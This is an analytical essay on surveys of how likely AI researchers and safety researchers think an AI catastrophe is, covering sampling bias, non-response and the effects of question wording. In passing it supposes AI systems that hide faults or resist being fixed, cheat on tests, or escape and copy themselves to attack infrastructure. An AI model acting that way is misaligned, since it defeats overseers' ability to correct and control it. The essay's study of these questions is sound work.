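Other experts agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, but most consider it less likely than safety researchers do. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, from December 2024, the median respondent gave a 10% probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, who were asked a slightly different question, gave a median of 25%. AI researchers in general worry more about disinformation and misuse than about misaligned AI.

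### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. They work on all kinds of AI, and some are safety researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The main question about catastrophe is how likely future AI advances are to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no time limit. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

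AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, which went to different respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by about two percentage points, which suggests a modest increase in concern. Some of that increase could be due to different people answering. People usually answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. Suppose 51 out of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%. The median is 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the mean rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

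Respondents also answered a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. The worst option was "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probability for that option was 5% in 2016. By 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, there were four questions about outcomes of this kind, including the three versions of the main one. Three of the four had a median of 5%, and the other had a median of 10%.

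The question with the higher median was about catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, so it is the closest of the four to the danger of power-seeking AI. Its answers were higher than those for AI advances in general, which is strange because advances in general include loss of control. The versions went to different people, so nobody was necessarily inconsistent, but mentioning control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

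The survey has important limitations. About 10% of the nearly 20,000 people invited in 2024 responded. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues it recruits from. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and AI had improved a great deal in that time.

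### How large is the gap?

The clearest comparison is between two 2023 surveys, Conjecture's of its own employees and AI Impacts' of AI researchers. They asked almost the same question, about the probability of AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 80% at Conjecture and 5% among AI researchers. Differences in wording can't explain much of a gap that large, so the two groups must have had different opinions. But Conjecture's staff gave far higher estimates than people in other surveys of the safety field, so this comparison exaggerates how far apart the two fields are.

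The Summit survey is a better guide to the safety field. Its question only covered the period up to 2100, which should lower the answers, but it didn't specify a cause, which should raise them. At least half of the attendees answered 25% or more, compared with 26% of AI researchers in 2024.

That 26% amounts to nearly 400 respondents, whereas only about 200 people in total answered the four surveys that asked the safety field for probabilities. These nearly 400 researchers gave estimates at least as high as the typical Summit attendee's, though some may never have worked on safety.

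However, the 2024 median of 10% matches the median Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found among safety and governance researchers in 2020. This doesn't show that AI researchers are now as concerned as the safety field, because the 2020 survey's answer options may have encouraged low answers and it took place more than four years earlier.

Some of the gap probably exists because people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to choose safety work. The survey at the Harvard event shows that interest in a subject can go together with very high estimates. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, and before it began they gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, higher than the mean among Summit attendees. They answered a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question.

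### Optimists who see a serious danger

Many AI researchers who see a substantial chance of catastrophe also expect AI to turn out well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from "high-level machine intelligence" were more likely than bad ones. The term means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

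Those who thought bad outcomes were more likely were just as uncertain, and 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

Surveys that ask only whether AI will be good or bad can easily be misread as evidence that experts aren't worried. Portfolio mentions a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Many of that 56% might also think AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

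AI researchers also take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, one of the ideas behind safety researchers' concern. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts asked about an explosion that would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument for it had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

But the typical respondent didn't expect AI to far surpass humans quickly. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 60% within 30 years. A slower transition would give people more time to notice and correct misaligned behaviour, which may be one reason AI researchers see less danger.

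They also seem to expect powerful AI later. According to Portfolio, respondents to the 2024 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The median Summit attendee gave artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, but it only had to automate more than 90% of jobs to count, so the two dates aren't directly comparable. Timelines probably don't explain much of the difference in concern, since they explained little of the disagreement among Summit attendees.

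### What AI researchers worry about most

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. These are the percentages of respondents in 2024 who answered "substantial" or "extreme", as Portfolio reports them:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
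| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses; authoritarian rulers control their populations; inequality grows | 69% to 72% each |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |

Misaligned AI ranks well below misuse on this list, but nearly half of respondents still thought it deserved substantial concern, even though most people in the field don't work on it. The scenarios differ greatly in how likely they are and how much harm they would do. False information is already spreading, so a researcher could be more concerned about deepfakes and still think that misaligned AI is more likely to cause human extinction.

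The 30-year limit may also have lowered concern about misaligned AI. Someone who doesn't expect machines to outperform people at every task until 2060 has little reason to fear a takeover before then, but might still give a high probability of extinction if the question had no deadline.

Existential risk is even less prominent when researchers describe their worries in their own words. University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about their concerns. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. More respondents raised control or alignment, and some may have meant the same danger without using the word "existential".

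The 3% is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because an open question reveals which worries come to mind first, and AI researchers have many, including bias, privacy, jobs and military uses. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance but sees biased hiring software at work every week may well write about the software. Still, the result shows that few AI researchers treat existential risk as their chief worry, whereas many safety researchers have built their careers around it.

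### Support for safety research and for slowing down

Most AI researchers want more work on safety, and support has grown. In 2016, 47% thought society should give AI safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later survey of machine learning researchers, found that 68% thought so. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more or much more safety research in the 2024 survey.

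Support for AI safety is only weak evidence that these experts fear AI takeover. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who wants self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians in the rain would support that, even if they had never heard of power-seeking AI.

The two fields disagree more about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The slower group included 9% who chose "much slower", up from 5% in the previous survey. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers in the same year, and more than 60% of them agreed with pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

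The questions differed, and it is easier to agree with a single statement than to choose the same position from a list of alternatives. AE Studio also recruited most of its respondents through two online forums. But the gap between 9% and more than 60% is so large that it probably reflects a real difference of opinion.

### Tool or agent?

Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts, about 9% of them safety researchers, helps explain why AI experts disagree. She found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group tended to think of AI as a tool that humans can control, and the other as an agent that humans might not be able to control.

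If AI is a tool, its makers can switch off a dangerous system and fix it as they would any faulty product. But an agent with its own goals might hide the fault or resist being fixed. Two experts who agree on how capable AI will become could therefore still give very different probabilities of a catastrophe if one expects a tool and the other expects an agent.

Among Field's respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample included too few safety researchers to explain this result. Even if all of them agreed, about 76% of the other respondents must have agreed too. But the statement covers every kind of catastrophe, so someone worried only about terrorists using AI to make a virus could also agree.

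Many of the experts were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the main reason safety researchers give for expecting AI systems to seek power. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Other AI researchers might worry more if they knew safety researchers' arguments, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about AI safety. Explaining the arguments doesn't convince everyone either. Of the 97 AI researchers Gates interviewed, 42 never called the argument about avoiding shutdown valid.

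### A study that compared 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of misaligned AI with other dangers. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer questions and explain their reasoning anonymously. They then see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with famous colleagues, and the explanations help people notice when they have misunderstood a question.

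In this study, 214 people completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They included academics, government officials and people who manage risk for large companies. Only nine said they worked at frontier AI companies. The panel overlaps with the safety field, since MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions participants from the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

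For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would take no additional steps to reduce AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, along with "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The probabilities are means.

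| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3.44 or lower | about 17% | 9% |

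False information was among the five most severe risks and misaligned AI wasn't, but misaligned AI had a higher chance of causing a catastrophe, at 17%. This is possible because the severity score also counts smaller harms. False information may do moderate damage almost every year, while misaligned AI may do little damage or a great deal.

Participants thought pragmatic measures would roughly halve the danger from misaligned AI. With such measures in place, they thought at least five risks were more likely than misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe: the three in the table with figures above 10%, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

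We shouldn't read too much into small differences between these figures. The estimate for power centralisation has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes the 17% for misaligned AI. Different people also rated each risk, with 125 participants claiming expertise in AI pursuing its own goals and 80 in power centralisation. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, the ranking depends partly on which subjects have the most worried specialists.

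### Why power-seeking AI is hard to find in the ranking

The category "AI pursuing its own goals" is broader than power-seeking AI. It covers any system that conflicts with human goals or values, and its definition includes seeking power as one possible result. A system that learns to cheat on a test would also fit.

Some of the danger from power-seeking AI may also be in the top category, "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues define these as abilities such as deception, hacking and self-proliferation that could cause mass harm, which might come from malicious people, misaligned AI or accidents. If an AI system escaped from its developer, copied itself onto thousands of computers and attacked a power grid, one participant could classify this as AI pursuing its own goals, and another as dangerous capabilities.

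The problem also affects a simpler question, in which participants chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years:

- Cyberattacks and weapons: 26.8%
- Power centralisation: 23.5%
- Disinformation, surveillance and influence: 22.1%
- Loss of a shared sense of reality: 21.6%
- Dangerous capabilities: 21.6%

AI pursuing its own goals wasn't among the five risks participants chose most often. Some people worried about AI takeover may have chosen dangerous capabilities instead, which would make the worry look less common than it is. Others may have chosen both, which would have made it look more common. Either way, opinion was widely spread. Even the most popular risk was chosen only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

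The comments show some of the disagreement about misaligned AI. In a summary that participants saw before the third round, one expert expected AI systems in 2030 to complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would make sustained attacks on infrastructure possible. Another argued that harm comes from the human values built into a model, and that AI has no goals of its own. Field found a similar division between people who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent.

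### Why the probabilities look so high

The 17% chance of catastrophe within five years isn't directly comparable with the 10% chance that AI researchers gave for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, because Saeri and colleagues set a far lower threshold. They counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost well over $100 billion, so a misaligned AI system that did the same amount of damage would count, even if it never threatened human control of the world.

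Participants could also have had very different disasters in mind. Global authoritarian rule and a financial loss of $100 billion both count as catastrophic on this scale, though most people would consider the first much worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also warn against treating the individual risks as separate chances of disaster, since one event could belong to several categories.

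The study's 2030 deadline also matters, because the median Summit attendee didn't expect an even chance of artificial general intelligence until 2033. A safety researcher could agree with the panel that human misuse is the greater danger until 2030 and still think that power-seeking AI is the greater danger over the rest of the century.

Participants may also have been more worried than other experts. Some volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues note that people who choose to answer surveys about AI risk may be unusually concerned about it.

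### Differences of opinion and differences of question

The table puts the main results for wider groups next to two from the safety field.

| Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Conjecture staff, 2023 | Probability of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 80%, mean 71% |
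| AI researchers (AI Impacts), 2023 | Almost the same as Conjecture's | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), 2024 | The same as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), 2024 | How much concern does powerful AI with badly set goals deserve over the next 30 years? | 46% answered "substantial" or "extreme" |
| AI researchers (University College London) | What concerns you about AI? (open question) | 3% named existential risk as their main concern |
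| AI experts (Field), 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues), 2025 | Probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI pursuing its own goals, with no new measures | Mean about 17% |

Safety researchers and AI researchers seem to disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe is, and differences in question wording probably don't explain the whole gap. The disagreement is about degree, since half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 put the probability at 10% or more. The two groups also appear to disagree about whether to slow AI down.

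Other differences in the table arise mainly because the surveys asked different questions. The same group of people could produce both the 3% in the open question and the 78% in Field's survey, and the panel's 17% is for a much smaller disaster than the AI researchers' 10%.

It is less clear whether safety researchers and other experts rank the dangers differently. AI researchers and the Delphi panel put misuse above misaligned AI, whereas the safety researchers surveyed by Clarke and his colleagues gave roughly equal probabilities to several scenarios. But that survey covered only existential catastrophes, while the other rankings included much smaller harms. To find out whether safety researchers rank power-seeking AI higher, both groups would have to be asked about the same list of dangers, with the same threshold of harm and the same deadline.

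## How well do the samples represent AI safety researchers?

Nobody seems to have surveyed a random sample of AI safety researchers, so we can't say reliably what percentage of them fear an AI catastrophe. A survey's results include only the opinions of people who entered the field, received an invitation and answered it.

All three filters matter to someone who wants to treat the researchers' worry as evidence that the danger is real, and the entry filter matters a great deal. Someone who only wants to know what AI safety researchers believe can ignore the entry filter, because people who never joined the field aren't part of the group, but the other two filters still matter.

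### How many people work on AI safety?

Organisations known for work on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, according to a count from September 2025. Roughly 600 did technical work and 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy. An earlier count by the same person gave about 400 for 2022. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI.

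The 59 Summit attendees who published their answers equal about 5% of the field by the 2025 count, and Bensinger's 44 respondents in 2021 equal about 11% of the 2022 figure. These samples are small, but their main weakness is that the respondents may not be typical of the field. A random sample of 59 people would usually estimate the share of researchers who answer 25% or more to within about 13 percentage points, whether the field had 1,100 members or 11,000. A much larger sample could be less accurate if its members were unusual.

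The size of the field is uncertain. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that about 18 people there did technical safety work, not the 10 in the count. But a researcher at a Cambridge institute thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on relevant subjects.

The figures for frontier AI companies differ even more. The count included 105 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that those three companies and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that this estimate lacks a clear definition of safety work. Company staff could therefore make up a tenth of the field or more than a quarter, and nobody has properly surveyed them.

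The field looks even larger if it includes everyone who publishes safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that major AI conferences accepted 34 papers on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Most papers have several authors, so the authors probably number in the thousands. Many have little connection to the organisations whose staff usually receive the surveys. At two leading conferences in 2026, only about 150 of 954 safety papers had an identifiable link to an organisation or funder in the AI safety community, compared with five of nine safety papers at three conferences in 2019.

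### What the people who didn't answer might think

Bensinger invited about 117 people and 44 answered. The median answer to his second question, about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, was 30%. Suppose that exactly half of the respondents, 22 people, answered 30% or more. The share among everyone he invited is then:

share of all 117 = (22 + number of the other 73 who would have answered 30% or more) ÷ 117

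Based on the survey alone, the share could be anywhere from 19% (22 out of 117), if none of the 73 people who didn't answer would have answered that high, to 81% (95 out of 117), if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how they would have answered.

| Assumption about the 73 | Share of all 117 at 30% or more |
|---|---|
| None | 19% to 81% |
| Between a quarter and three quarters would have answered 30% or more | 34% to 66% |
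| They were no more worried than the people who answered | 19% to 50% |
| They had the same views as the people who answered | 50% |

The second assumption seems reasonable to me only as a guess about people who all worked on long-term risks from AI. The third would make sense if worried researchers were more willing to respond, but those who expect disaster might also be too busy for surveys. Readers make the fourth assumption, usually without noticing, when they apply a survey's result to the whole field.

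Bensinger could have replaced these guesses with data by following up with a random 20 of the 73 nonrespondents until they answered. If eight of the 20 had said 30% or more, the best estimate for all 117 would be 44%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. He could also have adjusted for employer, since MIRI respondents were much more worried than OpenAI respondents, but many people named no employer.

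If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, the width of the range equals their share of those invited. In the scenario survey by Clarke and his colleagues, 75 of 135 people answered, so the share of invitees at or above the survey's median answer lies between about 28% and 72%. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 15%, which gives a range of 8% to 92%. That range is wider than Bensinger's, even though AI Impacts had more than 60 times as many respondents.

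A response rate above 50% also limits how far nonrespondents could have moved the median. In the scenario survey, even if all 60 people who did not respond held extreme views, the median for all 135 would still lie between the eighth-lowest and eighth-highest answers given. Bensinger's survey had more nonrespondents than respondents, so the missing answers could in principle have moved the median anywhere from 0% to 100%.

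We can't do this calculation for the Summit. The organisers published answers only from people who consented, and their summary doesn't include the number of people who attended or the number who answered but kept their answers private.

### How AI Impacts checked for bias

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers in general, but it has checked for non-response bias much more thoroughly than anyone seems to have done for safety researchers. In 2023 it collected about 21,800 names from six leading publication venues, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and received 2,778 responses.

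AI Impacts tried to stop people from deciding whether to answer its survey based on their opinions about risk. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also offered $50, which gives people with no strong feelings about AI a reason to take part. It first offered the money to a small group, then extended the offer to everyone when that group responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid group.

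Few people left after seeing the questions, as 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. Even if all of them would have put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment below 5%, the share of people answering 5% or more would fall only from about 50% to 42%. But this calculation leaves out the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

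AI Impacts looked up demographic details of people who hadn't responded. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's overall estimates of those risks.

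The most informative check was the median among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, and these people are unlikely to have answered because they were campaigning about AI risk. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the subject. AI safety researchers may well have been keener to answer, but they can't have produced the 5% median by themselves.

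The people who answered may still be atypical. Even those who have barely thought about AI risk may be more willing than their colleagues to speculate about the future. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to expected consequences of the research, such as support for slowing AI down. Based on this tiny informal poll, opinions could explain roughly 10% of refusals, though AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. Even if that figure were right, and all of those people put the risk below 5% while everyone else who didn't answer resembled the respondents, the share of researchers who put the risk at 5% or more would be 46% instead of 50%.

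AI Impacts acknowledges that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. It suggests paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ.

### What the critics say about the sample

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes interviews with researchers who distrusted the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect disaster. His refusal is an example of the nonresponse bias that AI Impacts was trying to measure. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

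Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that people with less email, especially junior researchers, were more likely to respond. That may be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

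Her other criticism, that the six venues don't include the leading conferences on AI ethics, is harder to answer. AI Impacts had added four venues since 2022 and found that opinions barely changed, but all four publish general AI research, so this is weak evidence about ethics researchers' opinions. The omission is a problem if a journalist calls the respondents "AI experts" in a headline, but not if the journalist describes them as people who publish at leading technical venues.

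Some critics also point out that AI Impacts receives funding from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has made AI risk a priority. AI Impacts replies that this work is easy to fund, so it has little reason to please any particular funder, and that it uses much of the money to pay respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

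The samples probably had too few researchers from frontier AI companies, and it is also unclear how this affected the results. In 2023, respondents in industry and in academia both had medians of at least 5%, but "industry" includes many companies that don't build frontier models.

### Who gets invited?

The Summit's guest list has attracted the most detailed criticism. One commenter wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for a cluster of people around effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

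Another commenter named five groups outside it:

- people close to MIRI
- supporters of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study risks from many AI systems interacting with each other and with society
- people close to Anthropic

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter who listed the groups also doubted that everyone at such a large event was a leader in the field. He thought a better test of diversity was whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group. He guessed that the Summit would get a middling score, though he didn't know who was on the list.

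An organiser accepted that the guests had been selected for views of this kind, and said this was fair for an event about existential risk. But they thought the published results showed how widely attendees disagreed.

We can treat the 30% guess like a response rate. If the invited cluster contains 30% of the field, and half of its members answer 25% or more, then between 15% and 85% of the whole field would do so. The guess was about thinking, not a count of people, but if it were roughly right for people too, we could infer little about the field as a whole. It's also unclear whether the median is too high or too low, because more guests from MIRI and PauseAI would probably have raised it, while more academics would probably have lowered it.

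Samples drawn from guest lists and personal contacts are especially likely to miss people in a divided field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers and finds that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. An organiser who asks safety researchers whom else to invite may therefore hear of few ethics researchers.

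AE Studio recruited through forum posts, so there is no list of invited people and the response rate cannot be calculated. A better survey would list people who have recently published safety papers and staff of safety organisations, including frontier companies, and sample each group at random. It could then report the results separately for each group, so that readers who define the field narrowly could ignore the groups they would exclude.

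### Do people join because they are already worried?

Even a perfect survey of safety researchers would face the circularity objection, which is that they are worried because worried people chose the field. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 graduate students, 1,000 are very worried about AI. If 10% of them and 0.5% of the rest go into AI safety, the field gains 100 very worried researchers and 45 others. About 69% of the new researchers are then very worried, compared with 10% of the students, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

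Job titles can have a similar effect. One commenter on the Summit results pointed out that people who worry about present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists. They are unlikely to attend an event about existential security.

People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk can hold very different views from other people. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a public talk at Harvard to about 180 people on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the talk. Only eight were faculty or academic researchers. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or more, whereas the median estimate among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%.

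Part of that gap may come from the wording, since respondents to the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Another question allows a cleaner comparison. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey.

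Expertise doesn't seem to explain the audience's high estimates. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well and people who knew them less well gave similar answers. Both groups had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the subject.

### The case for listening to specialists

Defenders of safety researchers can reply that they have studied the question most. We don't dismiss seismologists' warnings because they chose to study earthquakes. But the comparison is limited, because seismologists can test their ideas against thousands of past earthquakes, and nobody has observed an AI takeover.

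There is some evidence that concern increases with knowledge. Field asked AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Grace and colleagues also found that AI researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

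People may worry because they have learned the arguments, or they may read about AI safety because they were already worried, so both sides can explain these results. Only the first explanation would be a reason to trust the specialists.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues found that the safety community had close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk that its members would come to think alike. If they do, agreement among 59 researchers may be much weaker evidence than 59 independent opinions. The Summit's attendees gave estimates from 5% to 95%, so they hadn't converged on a number, but they may still share assumptions that outsiders would question.

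### What data could settle it?

Experiments can help test whether learning the arguments causes worry, because the researcher decides who reads what. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence that learning the arguments doesn't cause worry, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

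After the Harvard audience heard the arguments for about an hour, newcomers changed their estimates more often than experts did. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. But there was no comparison group, and people who had just heard a persuasive speaker may have felt some pressure to agree with him. We also don't know whether the changes lasted.

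A better study would record people's views before they enter the field and follow them for several years. AI safety fellowships offer a good opportunity, as many reportedly accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisers could ask every applicant to estimate the probability of catastrophe, ask again a year later, and compare those narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected. If both groups began with high estimates and changed little, selection would be the better explanation. If the accepted group became more worried than the rejected one, something about the fellowship must have caused the difference.

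AI safety researchers' concern might come from the arguments or from the company of worried colleagues. To tell which, researchers could pay another group to study the same material on their own, along with the best objections to it. They should also find people who have left AI safety. Someone who studied the danger for five years and concluded that it was small is just as informative as someone who became more worried, but would probably not be invited to a survey of AI safety researchers.

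## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

Wording can change the answers slightly or enormously. AI Impacts found that different versions of its question about extinction produced mean answers up to five percentage points apart. In an experiment on college graduates, asking in a new way changed the estimates by a factor of almost a million. Nobody seems to have run such experiments on AI safety researchers, so the evidence comes from other groups.

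### Three versions of one question

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave AI researchers one of three versions of its question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Because chance decided who saw which version, any large difference between the results should come from the wording. Grace and colleagues report these answers:

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
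| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The share who answered 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%. The 51% must belong to the version about control, because the other two had medians of 5%, which means that fewer than half answered 10% or more. The choice of version therefore affects comparisons over time. In 2024, 51% answered 10% or more across all three versions, which looks like no change when compared with the version about control but a ten-point rise when compared with the lowest result.

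The highest answers were for the version about control, although it covers only some of the catastrophes in the general version. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means, and the 2022 survey had a similar gap (20.5% against 15.7%). We can't estimate the risk from misuse by subtracting one group's answer from the other's, because the result would be negative. Conjecture's staff answered both kinds of question and gave a higher number for the broader one. People probably find it easier to be consistent when they see both.

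The 100-year deadline made little difference. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be chance, and left the median at 5%. In the survey by Clarke and his colleagues, a 50-year deadline halved the median. But that deadline was shorter, and the same people estimated the risk with and without it, which drew their attention to the difference.

### Five outcomes instead of one

AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* quotes the options, which run from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

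In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad", the worst of five possible outcomes, and the mean was 9%. Nearly all respondents to that question also answered one of three questions about extinction, where the mean answers were between 14% and 19%. If anything, answers to the five-outcome question should have been higher, because respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would exist, and "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction.

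A likely reason is that the five-way question lists good outcomes and has respondents divide probability among all five, while a question about extinction alone doesn't prompt them to consider other outcomes. But the effect isn't consistent. In 2022, the mean for the worst outcome was 14%, close to the 15.7% for the general question about extinction.

### Dates that don't fit together

The same researchers give very different dates for what sounds like the same event. According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042, but didn't give a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation until 2098. These dates are 56 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks.

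Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and don't know what causes it. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

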